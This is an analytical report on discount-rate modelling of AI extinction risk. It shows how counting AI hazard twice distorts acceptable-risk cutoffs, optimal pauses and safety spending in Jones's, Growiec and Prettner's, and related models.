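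If extinction occurs, the planner loses about 1/R years of life. When R is 0.10%, the planner risks losing about 1,000 years for a gain worth 5.7 years, which suggests a cutoff of about 0.57% for acceptable risk. When R is 0.04%, the loss is about 2,500 years and the cutoff is about 0.23%. The exact cutoffs are slightly lower because the planner also discounts the gain a little. For small values of R, the cutoff is nearly proportional to R, so reducing R by 60% reduces the acceptable risk by almost 60%.

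The extra years lie far in the future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on whether extinction risk undermines concern for the distant future, notes that Stern's 0.1% annual extinction risk implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years. At 0.04% a year, humanity's chance of lasting that long rises from less than 1% to about 14% (own arithmetic).

At a discount rate of 2%, removing the double-counted 0.06 points lengthens the discounted future only from 50 years to 51.5. It also gives slightly more weight to the gains from AI, which partly offsets the effect of the longer future. Above a rate of 4.8%, the extra weight on the gains has the larger effect, so a lower rate raises the cutoff even with γ = 2 (own arithmetic). A planner that impatient gives little weight to the period when faster growth brings benefits, and a lower rate increases that weight.

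The fall in the cutoff requires ordinary growth as well as a ceiling on utility. If consumption did not grow without AI, the world without AI would never catch up, and with γ = 2 the cutoff would be about 14.2% at both 0.10% and 0.04% (own arithmetic). A lower discount rate gives more weight to generations who would be rich even without AI, so it adds more to the value of the world without AI than to that of the world with it. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the commentary on Jones's paper, points to this mechanism in its discussion of the singularity.

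With logarithmic utility, the gap widens by 0.08 units every year. A lower discount rate gives more weight to later years, when AI's advantage is greatest, so the cutoff rises. That result depends on 10% growth continuing almost indefinitely, which would multiply consumption by a 44-digit number after 1,000 years. If growth instead returned to 2% after 40 years, removing the double count from Stern's rate would lower the logarithmic cutoff too, from 10.8% to 5.4% (own arithmetic).

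As the table shows, even a curvature of 1.01 reverses the direction of the correction at these low rates. Utility then has an upper limit, but it is so distant that it matters only to a patient planner. Jones's stand-in for logarithmic utility works well at his own rate of 2%, but at Stern's rate it would get both the size and the direction of the correction wrong.

### The same pattern in Growiec and Prettner's results

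Growiec and Prettner calculate cutoffs for an AI that either causes extinction immediately or brings rapid growth with no further danger. Their planner values life much more highly than Jones's, so most of their cutoffs are far lower than his. The table gives their cutoffs, converted to percentages, for growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it.

| Curvature (γ) | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
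|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 69.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.080% | 0.217% | 0.280% | 0.278% |
| 2 | 0.00020% | 0.00071% | 0.00115% | 0.00127% |

A lower discount rate raises the cutoff when γ = 1 and lowers it when γ = 2. When γ = 1.5, the cutoff is highest at a rate of about 3.6% and falls on either side (own arithmetic). Growiec and Prettner write without qualification that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, because a lower discount rate makes rapid future growth more valuable. Their table supports this for γ = 1 but contradicts it in most cases with γ = 1.5 or 2. Their explanation omits that a lower rate also raises the value of the future without AI, which extinction would destroy.

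The paper also tests a curvature of 0.7. In most of those cases, welfare is infinite with AI and finite without it, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At a rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite both with and without AI, so the planner can't compare the two.

If Growiec and Prettner's discount rate included the 0.06 percentage points for AI risk, removing them would leave the cutoff at 0.28% in their main case, with a 3% rate and γ = 1.5. At their lowest rate, 0.2%, the cutoff would fall from 0.080% to 0.059% with γ = 1.5 and rise from 87.9% to 89.7% with γ = 1 (own arithmetic).

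One printed cutoff appears to be a copying error, which anyone reusing these results would need to correct. For γ = 1.5 and a rate of 1%, the table gives 0.00169261 for both 5% and 10% growth, although faster growth ought to make AI more attractive. Recalculating both entries confirms the one for 10% growth but gives about 0.00114 for 5%. The 5% entry also looks wrong beside a companion table, which adds a very small chance of later extinction and gives 0.0011255 for the same case.

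The other slip is in the main case, where the table gives a cutoff of 0.00280447, or 0.28%, but the text puts it at "about 0.0028%". This makes the planner seem a hundred times more cautious than the model implies. The correct figure is still small, so the slip does not affect Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that society should tolerate little risk.

### When AI reduces other dangers

In the model so far, AI changes growth but the other hazard stays at 0.04% a year. Once that hazard is a separate term, the modeller can also let AI change it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an essay on when to build AI more capable than people, compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient may accept a considerable risk of dying during the operation to escape a smaller daily risk that would otherwise continue.

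If AI halves the other hazard, the corrected effective rate is 0.04% without AI and 0.02% with it. Humanity's expected survival time then rises from 2,500 to 5,000 years, and with γ = 2 the cutoff rises from 0.22% to about 50%. The table shows other cases, calculated for this report with γ = 2. Its last column adds the mistaken 0.06 percentage points to the rate both with and without AI.

| Effect of AI on the 0.04% hazard | Correct p* | p* with the double count |
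|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22% | 0.54% |
| Falls by a tenth | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Falls by half | 50.1% | 20.5% |
| Falls by half, but only for a century | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Rises to 0.05% | No risk acceptable | No risk acceptable |

When AI permanently lowers the hazard, the double count makes the planner too cautious. Halving the hazard halves the correct discount rate but lowers the inflated rate only from 0.10% to 0.08%, because the inflated rate includes the same spurious AI hazard in both cases. The planner therefore misses most of the benefit. Removing the double count raises the highest one-off AI risk worth taking from 20.5% to 50.1%. If AI affects only growth, removing the double count lowers this cutoff.

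A permanent 10% cut in the other hazard is worth far more to this patient planner than growth of 10% a year. But if AI raised that hazard from 0.0400% to 0.0401%, the extra danger would outweigh all the benefits of faster growth (own arithmetic). No forecast of AI's effect on nuclear war or pandemics is nearly that precise, so at very low discount rates the model can't show with any confidence whether a planner should adopt AI.

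How long the reduction lasts matters as much as its size. Halving the hazard for a century prevents only about two percentage points of extinction risk, and the cutoff rises to roughly that level. A planner should also credit AI only with reductions that society could not achieve more safely. If a treaty could reduce the risk of nuclear war by as much as AI would, that reduction should not count in favor of taking the AI risk.

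The effect is smaller at ordinary discount rates but does not disappear. In Jones's model with a rate of 2% and γ = 2, cutting the other hazard by 0.02 percentage points raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 5.8%. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, adding a fixed hazard of 0.04% to their 3% rate leaves the cutoff at 0.28%, which fits their view that a small constant hazard would not affect the results qualitatively. That view does not extend to a hazard that AI changes. If AI halves the 0.04% hazard, the cutoff rises to 0.94% (own arithmetic). Their planner gains more from that cut of 0.02 points than from growth accelerating to 30% a year.

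A cutoff of 50% may seem a reason to distrust the method. If ten successive technologies each halved the remaining hazard but carried an extinction risk just below 50%, the planner would accept all ten, and humanity's chance of surviving them would be about one in a thousand (own arithmetic). The commentary on Jones mentions a similar problem, in which a planner who maximises expected welfare keeps accepting 50-50 bets between extinction and slightly more than twice the welfare.

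These models cap utility per person but not the number of years over which the planner adds it up. Bommier and Zuber's catastrophe-averse planner would accept much less risk. With the earlier numbers, in which each generation adds half as much value as the one before, halving the hazard would justify a one-off risk of only about 0.6% (own arithmetic, assuming thirty-year generations and no growth).

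### When AI lengthens lives

Jones's best-known result works the same way, except that AI reduces individual mortality instead of the extinction hazard. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, his effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The cutoff for AI with 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect how much life there will be.

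Most of the increase comes from the change in the discount rate. If extra consumption were worth nothing, the future would be worth a constant divided by R, and the cutoff would be 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. This is why the cutoffs approach 25% as curvature increases. The same figure appears in the commentary on Jones for an AI that doubles life expectancy.

Jones then makes the planner more patient, so that the effective rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. In the singularity case, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2% with γ = 2 and reaches 91.0% with γ = 3. The planner accepts this much risk because the effective rate with AI is one-eleventh of the rate without it, which makes the future about eleven times more valuable.

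A double count would have a large effect here. If Jones's rates were correct and a modeller added 0.06 points for AI to both, they would become 0.61% and 0.11%. The future with AI would then be only about five and a half times as valuable as one without it, and the cutoff would fall from 91% to about 83%. If AI left mortality unchanged, the same mistake would raise the cutoff slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3% (own arithmetic). Jones gives no sign that his rate includes such an allowance, so the example shows how fragile the 91% figure is but doesn't show that it is wrong.

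The mortality result also depends on Jones's fixed birth rate per head, which makes the population grow permanently faster when mortality falls. To show that this assumption isn't essential, he describes a world without discounting in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. But the population still becomes larger. If births fell to keep it constant, this benefit of AI would disappear, while a lower extinction hazard would still count in full.

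harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, replaces Jones's separate birth and death rates with a single rate of population growth. The acceptable risk then rises in a straight line with population growth under AI and eventually passes 100%, which makes no sense as a probability. The formula breaks down because population growth has by then overtaken the discount rate, so welfare with AI is infinite.

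When AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a 52% risk of extinction is worth taking in harsimony's version. This cutoff falls to 36% if the value of population is logarithmic, and to 8% under a function with stronger diminishing returns. Both alternatives give additional people diminishing value, much as γ = 2 does for additional consumption. The assumptions about AI are the same in all three cases, so the way a larger population is valued changes the cutoff here more than a double count of 0.06 points would change most of the cutoffs above.

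Jones's later version, which uses separate discount rates for individuals and society, is less sensitive to removing the double count. If consumption gains are given no value and AI halves mortality, the highest risk worth taking is 25% at any social discount rate, because that rate cancels out. Removing 0.06 percentage points from the individual rate would raise this cutoff only to 25.8% (our calculation).

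## What happens to lasting AI risk, pauses and safety spending?

Counting AI risk twice usually makes a planner accept too much lasting AI hazard, wait too short a time for a safer system and spend too little on safety. All three errors occur because the double count shortens the future that the planner expects to lose, and this effect is largest for a patient planner.

### Lasting hazard

Counting a lasting AI hazard twice makes AI look less costly than it is, whatever the size of the hazard. With constant welfare, a perfectly patient planner values the future at 1/h without AI and 1/(h + a) with it, so the share that remains after adoption is

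h / (h + a)

If the pure rate already contains the AI hazard, the model adds a to both options, and the remaining share appears to be

(h + a) / (h + 2a)

This fraction is larger than the correct one for any positive a, because (h + a)² exceeds h(h + 2a) by a². In the earlier example, with h = 0.04% and a = 0.06%, AI appeared to eliminate 37.5% of the future instead of 60%.

The error instead makes the planner too cautious if the modeller adds the extra hazard only to the option with AI. A modeller might multiply welfare by the chance of surviving AI and then also raise the discount rate in the AI scenario, on the grounds that its future is less certain. The rates are then 0.04% without AI and 0.16% with it, and AI appears to reduce the value of the future by 75%. This one-sided mistake matters even for a planner with impatience of 1%. The true reduction is then 5.5%, while the ordinary double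 count gives 5.2% and the one-sided mistake gives 10.3% (own arithmetic).

Faster growth can compensate for some lasting AI hazard. The table gives the highest yearly hazard worth accepting under the same assumptions as the one-off cutoffs, with 10% growth with AI and 2% without it (this report's calculations).

| Curvature (γ) | Rate of 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.00% | 1.94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.108% | 0.047% | 0.752% | 0.744% |
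| 2 | 0.00054% | 0.00009% | 0.100% | 0.096% |

Removing the double count lowers the acceptable lasting hazard in both rows, whereas it raised the cutoff for a one-off risk under logarithmic utility. An extra hazard of 0.05% a year more than halves an expected future of 2,500 years but shortens one of 50 years by only about 2%. A more patient planner therefore loses more from a lasting hazard, whatever the curvature of utility.

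With γ = 2, the correction is also much larger than for a one-off risk. A small lasting hazard a removes a fraction a/R of the future, so the acceptable hazard is roughly R times the one-off cutoff. Cutting R by 60% also lowers the one-off cutoff by almost 60%, so the acceptable hazard falls by about five-sixths.

Growiec and Prettner find the same pattern in a model where the yearly hazard rises with consumption towards a ceiling. With 30% growth, the hazard nearly reaches that ceiling within a decade (this report's calculation), so the ceiling acts almost like a constant lasting hazard. These are the highest ceilings their planner would accept, converted to percentages per year.

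| Curvature (γ) | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | 8.54% | 8.86% | 9.16% |
| 1 | 0.41% | 1.06% | 1.65% | 1.96% |
| 1.5 | 0.00016% | 0.0022% | 0.0088% | 0.0149% |
| 2 | 0.0000004% | 0.000007% | 0.00004% | 0.00007% |

The tolerated hazard rises with the discount rate in every row. If the rate included 0.06 percentage points for AI, removing them would lower the tolerated hazard by about 2% in the main case (γ = 1.5 and a 3% rate) and by almost half at a rate of 0.2% (own arithmetic). Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption without limit. With γ = 1.5 or 2, their planner then refuses AI at every discount rate unless the hazard is practically zero.

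A planner can limit a lasting hazard by switching the AI off. Jones's simple model assumes that growth then stops, which gives the planner a strong reason to keep the AI running. *'The AI Dilemma'*, the commentary on his paper, lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. With that change, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the planner no longer switches the AI on.

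### When waiting pays

Suppose that a one-off AI risk, p, falls while researchers work on safety. Let u₀ be yearly utility before adoption and u_A yearly utility afterwards. A planner who waits one more year gives up the expected benefit of using AI during that year, which is (1 − p)u_A − u₀. In return, the risk falls by some amount d. The whole future with AI is worth u_A/R, so the reduction is worth d × u_A/R. Waiting pays as long as this is more than the benefit given up, or

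d > R × [(1 − p) − u₀/u_A]

The required fall in risk is proportional to R, so a double count makes waiting look less worthwhile than it is. The table uses Jones's utility function with γ = 2, a starting risk of 5%, and an AI that makes everyone immensely rich at once, which raises yearly utility from 6 to 7. The last two columns assume that waiting reduces the risk at a rate of 10% a year (own arithmetic).

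| Effective discount rate | Required yearly fall in p | Best waiting time | Risk at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.004 points | 45 years | 0.06% |
| 0.10% | 0.009 points | 36 years | 0.14% |
| 1.94% | 0.180 points | 7.7 years | 2.3% |
| 2.00% | 0.186 points | 7.4 years | 2.4% |

A patient planner who counts AI risk twice would adopt AI nine years too early, when the risk is still more than twice the level at which they should adopt it. At ordinary discount rates, the mistake shortens the wait by about three months. If the risk is above one in seven, adopting AI would be worse than never having it, so the planner should wait even if the risk isn't falling.

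The planner would still wait even if life with AI were so good that present welfare hardly counted beside it, meaning that u₀/u_A was close to zero. The wait would last until the risk fell to 0.4% using the correct discount rate, or to 1% with the double count (own arithmetic).

The rule rests on several simplifications. It holds yearly utility constant before and after adoption, and it compares adopting now only with adopting slightly later. If safety research starts slowly and then speeds up, a planner who stops at the first year that fails the test may miss a longer wait that would have paid. The rule also uses the same discount rate before and after adoption. If the rate is R₀ before adoption and R_A afterwards, waiting pays while

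d > R₀ × (1 − p) − R_A × u₀/u_A

Suppose that AI would halve the other hazard of 0.04%. Each year of waiting would then prolong a danger that AI would reduce, so at a risk of 5%, the required fall rises from 0.004 to 0.021 percentage points a year. With the double count, it is 0.026 points (own arithmetic). The double count still overstates the case against waiting, but by a much smaller proportion than if AI left the other hazard unchanged.

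The systems already in use may also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates "state hazard", which builds up each month a model is in use, from "step hazard", which comes from advancing to a more capable model. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. If today's systems carried a hazard of 0.1% a year that ended when a safer system replaced them, the required fall in the example would be about 0.1 points a year instead of 0.004 (own arithmetic). The hazard during a pause can therefore matter far more than a double count of 0.06 points.

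Safety research may also be less productive than the planner hopes. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. In the full-speed scenario, which relies on judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75%. A regulator in the model wants to cap the monthly hazard and delay development by no more than a year. It can do both only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

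One of Gan's policies first puts all computing power into safety, then repeats the full-speed development path. By then the company has more computing power, so development needs a smaller share and more is left for safety. At the lowest productivity at which both promises hold under this policy, the risk is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan reports risk and lost service separately, so an allowance for extinction built into a discount rate could not affect the 8%.

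### Pauses before a lasting hazard

*‘The AI Dilemma’* also tests a pause when the AI hazard is lasting. AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly hazard. A six-month pause lowers that hazard to 0.95% or 0.90%. The economy grows by 2% a year during the pause and again after the AI is switched off. The planner always runs the AI for longer after a pause, because the AI is then safer.

The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.90%. In the best case, the discounted value of the future rises by 3.27%. Otherwise, the loss from delaying the benefits of growth exceeds the value of the extra safety, and the discounted value falls by up to about 0.4%. According to the commentary, these figures should not be taken literally. The analysis also assumes that time alone makes AI safer, although the commentary acknowledges that a pause would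 need to come with investment in safety research.

The original results include pauses of 5 and 13 years when the planner can choose the length of the pause and each year of pausing lowers the hazard by 10% or 20%. At 10% a year, these pauses reduce the hazard from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27%, respectively. A lower discount rate lengthened the pause considerably at low curvature, but at higher curvature the original table showed no worthwhile pause.

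That last result was partly due to a programming error. According to a correction dated 14 August 2025, the code had looked for the best pause only near the point where its search began, and a wider search finds worthwhile pauses that the table missed. The post still contains the original table and its discussion, so a reader who skips the correction will get too negative a view of pauses.

Recalculating one case supports this. With γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and a hazard that falls by 10% a year, the best pause lasts about 14 years and raises the value of the future by about 1% compared with starting immediately (own arithmetic). The gain is small because this planner benefits little from AI. Without a pause, the planner would run the AI for only about two and a half years.

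### Paying for safety

Even if humanity is certain to adopt AI, the planner can still pay to make it safer. Extinction on the day of adoption would lose 2,500 years of present welfare at the correct discount rate of 0.04%, but double counting reduces this loss to 1,000 years. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a programme that lowers the one-off risk by one in a million is worth 1.5% of a year's consumption, but a planner who counts AI risk twice would pay only 0.6%. At a 2% discount rate, the programme is worth 0.03% with or without the correction (own arithmetic).

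This applies to a single payment made today. Growiec and Prettner instead calculate the share of consumption their planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk entirely. They use γ = 1 because with higher curvature the planner would either refuse AI or give up almost everything. With 30% growth and a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 98% of consumption at a discount rate of 1%, 87.5% at 3% and 81% at 5%. Lowering the 3% rate by 0.06 percentage points raises the share only to 87.7% (own arithmetic). The rate has little effect because the planner discounts the yearly payments as well as the benefits, and it would cancel out if consumption were constant.

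The discount rate does not cancel out when the planner gives up consumption to remove a lasting hazard. For a very small hazard, the planner would give up 78% of consumption at a discount rate of 0.2%, 7% at 1% and 1% at 3%. Growiec and Prettner give the ceiling of that hazard as 0.0001% a year, but their results match a ceiling of 0.001% (own arithmetic). It is worth checking which they intended before reusing the figures, because with the lower ceiling the planner would give up about 14% of consumption at the 0.2% rate, not 78%.

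They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Correcting any double count in their discount rate would strengthen that conclusion, because it would raise the amounts the planner is willing to pay. A better objection is that the planner would be paying for complete safety, and nobody knows how much money would achieve that, or whether any amount would.

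Donors also have to decide when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* refers to earlier research on patient donors, who discount at a low rate that allows for existential risks and should therefore invest now to give more later. In the discussion below it, a reader interprets the model's discount rate as extinction risk from causes other than AI and calls 2% "way too high" for that purpose. If the interpretation is right, the model doesn't count AI risk twice, but too high a rate would still make donors spend sooner, because they would undervalue what their savings could do later.

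### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become less willing to prevent it. The higher risk makes them more impatient, so they invest less in projects whose benefits come later, including projects that would reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner call this destabilising, since a society whose risk has risen would find it harder to bring that risk back down.

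Growiec and Prettner make one exception, for cases where people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. People can then approve the measure and also revise their estimate of the risk back down. Growiec and Prettner suggest a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities as an example. The exception is broad, because hardly anyone would propose a safety measure without believing that it would lower the risk.

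Separating the AI hazard, which a policy can lower, from the hazard it can't lower shows when the paradox holds. The table gives the value, in years of present welfare, of each of three permanent reductions in the AI hazard to a perfectly patient planner (own calculations).

| Planner's beliefs | Remove the AI hazard | Cut it by 0.01 points | Cut it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other hazard 0.04%, AI hazard 0.06% | 1,500 | 111 | 64 |
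| AI hazard twice as high | 1,875 | 42 | 51 |
| Other hazard twice as high | 536 | 55 | 32 |

A higher hazard from other causes makes every AI policy less valuable, as the paradox predicts, because people saved from AI are more likely to die from something else. A higher AI hazard raises the value of a policy that removes that hazard completely. But it can lower the value of a policy that removes only a small part of it, even if the planner is certain that the policy works, because the remaining AI hazard still shortens the future. The exception is therefore incomplete, since a planner who believes a policy works will place some value on it, but a higher AI hazard raises that value only if the policy removes enough of the hazard.

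A double count exaggerates the paradox. Removing the AI hazard should lower the planner's rate from 0.10% to 0.04%, a gain of 1,500 years. If the pure rate also includes an allowance for AI and the modeller keeps it after the policy succeeds, the planner's rate falls only from 0.16% to 0.10%, and the gain appears to be 375 years. That estimate is three-quarters too low because the model still discounts for a danger that no longer exists.

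The paradox also seems a poor explanation of present behaviour. Growiec and Prettner offer it as a reason why humanity invests too little in prevention, but they also observe that political decisions seem to treat extinction risk as close to zero, and people who ignore a risk can't be impatient because of it. The paradox fits better as a prediction of what might happen if people began to take the risk seriously, but Growiec and Prettner don't test that prediction against behavioural evidence.

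### Does a dangerous world lower the value of safety?

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any impatience. *High risk, low reward* is his reply to those who hold both that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

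v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century. This holds at any level of risk, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one more century. If f is instead a fixed cut in percentage points, it is worth f × v/r, where r is the risk per century. Such a cut is worth a hundred times more at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%. People who think extinction is more likely therefore have less reason to reduce the risk by a given number of percentage points.

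Thorstad tries several assumptions that might avoid this result. If the value of each century rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at r = 20% and 50 centuries at r = 0.2%. If value rises with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at r = 20% and almost 50,000 at r = 0.2%. Faster growth in value strengthens the case for prevention, but much more for optimists than for pessimists. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century when r is 20%.

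The v/r in this model plays the same role as 1/R in the calculations above, so a double count would make Thorstad's argument look stronger than it is. A hazard of 0.04% a year is a risk of 3.9% per century, and 0.10% a year is 9.5%. In his model, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 26 years of welfare at the lower hazard and 11 at the higher (own arithmetic). Someone who took AI risk from a discount rate and then added it again would wrongly conclude that safety work was worth less than half its true value.

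Thorstad's simplest model fits AI badly if the danger comes mainly at the moment of adoption. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, points out that superintelligent AI may kill everyone, but that the danger may not persist if humanity gets through the transition. Such a system may also prove impossible to build, in which case it never posed a danger. With a one-off risk, each percentage point removed is worth the same, 0.01/R years, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, so halving a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as halving a 2% risk. Pessimism about AI therefore makes a proportional cut more valuable, and only pessimism about the hazards that remain afterwards, which means a higher R, makes it less valuable.

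Thorstad thinks pessimists need something of this kind, because they can defend the great importance of prevention only if risk is high now and soon falls to a very low level. He calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and considers it poorly supported. *Extinction risk and longtermism* answers that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. A benevolent AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals might remove most other dangers, and so might settlements in space. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement.

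Even a small chance that the risk falls to a very low level greatly increases the expected length of humanity's future. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century, which gives an expected 448 years, and a 5% chance that it falls to 0.001% a year, which gives 100,000 years. The overall expectation is then about 5,400 years, twelve times as long as if the risk were certain to stay high (own arithmetic). If the chance of the low risk is only 0.5%, the expectation is about 950 years, so the result depends heavily on how likely the risk is to fall. Thorstad's formula is correct for a risk known to be constant, but a planner who is unsure about the risk should calculate the expected length of the future at each possible risk level and average the results, instead of putting an average risk into the formula.

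## How can a model keep extinction risk and impatience apart?

Environmental economists faced this problem decades before anyone modelled AI. Some of them represented disaster as a probability that depends on what society does and kept a separate rate for impatience, rather than raising the discount rate to allow for disaster.

### Hazards that respond to policy

Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, imagines a society that lives off a mineral stock of unknown size. Once extraction exceeds the stock, consumption falls to zero permanently. The planner multiplies utility at each date by the probability that the mineral hasn't run out, and separately discounts it at a rate that Cropper describes as a preference for current consumption. Because this rate reflects only impatience, the risk of running out isn't counted twice.

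Let C be yearly extraction and k the chance of running out per unit extracted, so that the yearly hazard is kC. Cropper's condition for the best plan can then take this form:

growth rate of C = [−(ρ + kC) + k × u(C)/u′(C)] / γ

Here u′(C) is the utility of one more unit. The hazard is added to impatience in the first bracket and speeds up extraction, as it would in any discount rate. The other term exists only because the planner can lower the hazard by extracting less, and it slows extraction. If utility is the square root of consumption, a hazard of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the discount rate, while the other term subtracts two (own arithmetic). Cropper combines the two effects into a "conservation motive", which is always positive for the utility functions she considers. A modeller who only added the hazard to the discount rate would therefore get the direction of the net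 effect wrong.

Later models applied the idea to pollution. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, study an irreversible catastrophe whose risk depends on accumulated pollution. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, find that a climate hazard both raises the discount rate and makes it depend on policy. In the published version, they conclude that greenhouse gas emissions should stop at some finite date, so that the risk eventually vanishes. Polluters in unregulated markets ignore the effect of their emissions on the hazard, because everyone shares the danger that each polluter creates.

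Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *The management of fragile resources*, derive a general condition for the long run. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and pollution does no other harm. If X is the stock of pollution, a(X) the yearly hazard it causes and d the rate at which pollution decays, the condition becomes

welfare from one more unit of pollution = a′(X) × W / (ρ + a(X) + d)

Society should pollute until the benefit of one more unit equals the expected loss it causes for as long as it lingers. The term a′(X) is the extra yearly hazard from that unit, and W is the value of the future that extinction would destroy. In a model of AI, X could be the scale on which society uses the technology. An allowance for AI risk left in ρ would reduce W and increase the denominator, so the planner would underestimate the expected loss for two reasons.

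If society's actions don't affect the hazard, a′(X) is zero and the planner has no reason to hold back, however large the hazard. In one of Tsur and Zemel's examples, each unit of pollution adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard, and unrestrained pollution reaches 20 units. The catastrophe permanently cuts income to 5% of its former level. The planner lets pollution settle at 9.4 units, where the hazard is 9.4% a year. If the hazard were fixed, pollution would still reach 20 units.

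Tsur and Zemel also consider disasters that do damage and can happen again, such as severe hurricanes. The relevant discount rate then excludes the hazard, because life continues after each disaster. An AI accident that destroyed a city would be this kind of disaster, so a model should multiply its probability by the damage and not add it to the discount rate. In their examples, Tsur and Zemel keep a 3% rate beside the hazard and don't say what it represents, so it's unclear whether the two overlap, as it is in most of the AI models.

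### The same savings, different policies

A discount rate that fits people's saving may not show how they would respond to a catastrophe they could prevent. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013) show this in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* by comparing two planners. One adds up discounted utilities with a pure rate of 1.5%, which Nordhaus had based on market interest rates. The other has no impatience but discounts because of an aversion to catastrophes, as in Bommier and Zuber's earlier work. Bommier and colleagues set the strength of this aversion so that both planners discount at the same rate in the long run. As long as nobody can change the hazard, the two save and invest almost identically, even after a 5% rise in productivity.

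The planners choose different paths when the hazard rises with the amount of carbon in the atmosphere. In the low-risk case, the hazard is about 0.01% a year when carbon reaches three times its pre-industrial amount, and a collapse cuts consumption to 85% below its starting level. The impatient planner never switches to cleaner technology and stays close to business as usual. The catastrophe-averse planner begins to switch after fifteen periods and keeps carbon below twice its pre-industrial amount. The two planners choose roughly the same path only when Bommier and colleagues multiply the hazard by 100.

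Part of the reason is visible in a simple case. If consumption and the hazard a are constant and both planners discount at the same rate, the catastrophe-averse planner will give up more consumption for a small cut in the hazard by a factor of

1 + ρ/a

where ρ is the other planner's impatience. With 1.5% impatience and a hazard of 0.01%, the factor is 151. At a hazard of 1%, which some people would consider realistic for AI, it is only 2.5 (own arithmetic). Impatience shrinks the future that a catastrophe would destroy and leaves the value of consumption today unchanged. Aversion to catastrophe reduces both in the same proportion, so the reduction cancels when the planner trades one against the other.

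The same saving behaviour is therefore compatible with very different amounts of safety spending, even if none of the 1.5% stands for extinction risk.

Bommier and colleagues repeat the comparison using Stern's 0.1% as the pure rate, and the two planners' policies become very similar, mainly because the impatient planner now cuts emissions much more. But Stern's 0.1% was an allowance for extinction, and the model already includes a hazard of 0.001% a year for natural events. Unless the 0.1% now stands for impatience, the natural hazard is counted twice. The overlap is a hundredth of the pure rate and could hardly affect the results.

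Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, use the same 0.1% more carefully. They set impatience to zero and enter Stern's figure as a baseline extinction hazard, which leaves no allowance for extinction in the pure rate. Each degree of warming above 1°C adds to that hazard. They compare business as usual with policies that limit warming to 3°C or 2°C.

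The results are extremely sensitive to the added hazard. Suppose the planner adds up everyone's welfare, γ is 2 and warming does no economic damage. Business as usual is then better than the 3°C policy if warming doesn't affect extinction risk. An extra hazard of one in ten million a year per degree, the smallest Méjean and colleagues tried, reverses the choice. If the planner cares about average welfare instead, reversing the choice takes an extra hazard of about three in a million.

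Removing impatience doesn't always leave the extinction hazard as the only source of discounting. For example, a planner who cares about average wellbeing gives later generations less weight than their chance of existing would justify. This is because people in distant generations exist only if humanity lasts a long time, and each person then makes up a smaller share of the average.

### Why a constant hazard suits AI badly

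At Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years (own arithmetic). Stern needed a rate for climate policy over the next few centuries, and his formula works well enough for that. The later years matter much more for AI, where extinction could deprive humanity of a very long future.

Suppose AI carries a hazard of 0.06% a year, as in the running example, which amounts to a 4.4% chance of extinction over 75 years. If the same total risk falls entirely within the next thirty years, the hazard is 0.15% a year for those years and zero afterwards. In that case, with the other hazard at 0.04% a year and no impatience, the future with AI is worth about 2,391 years of present welfare. If the 0.06% hazard continues for ever, the future is worth only 1,000 years (own arithmetic). Both assumptions fit the same forecast for 2100, so a modeller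 can't tell from that forecast alone how much of the future AI puts at risk.

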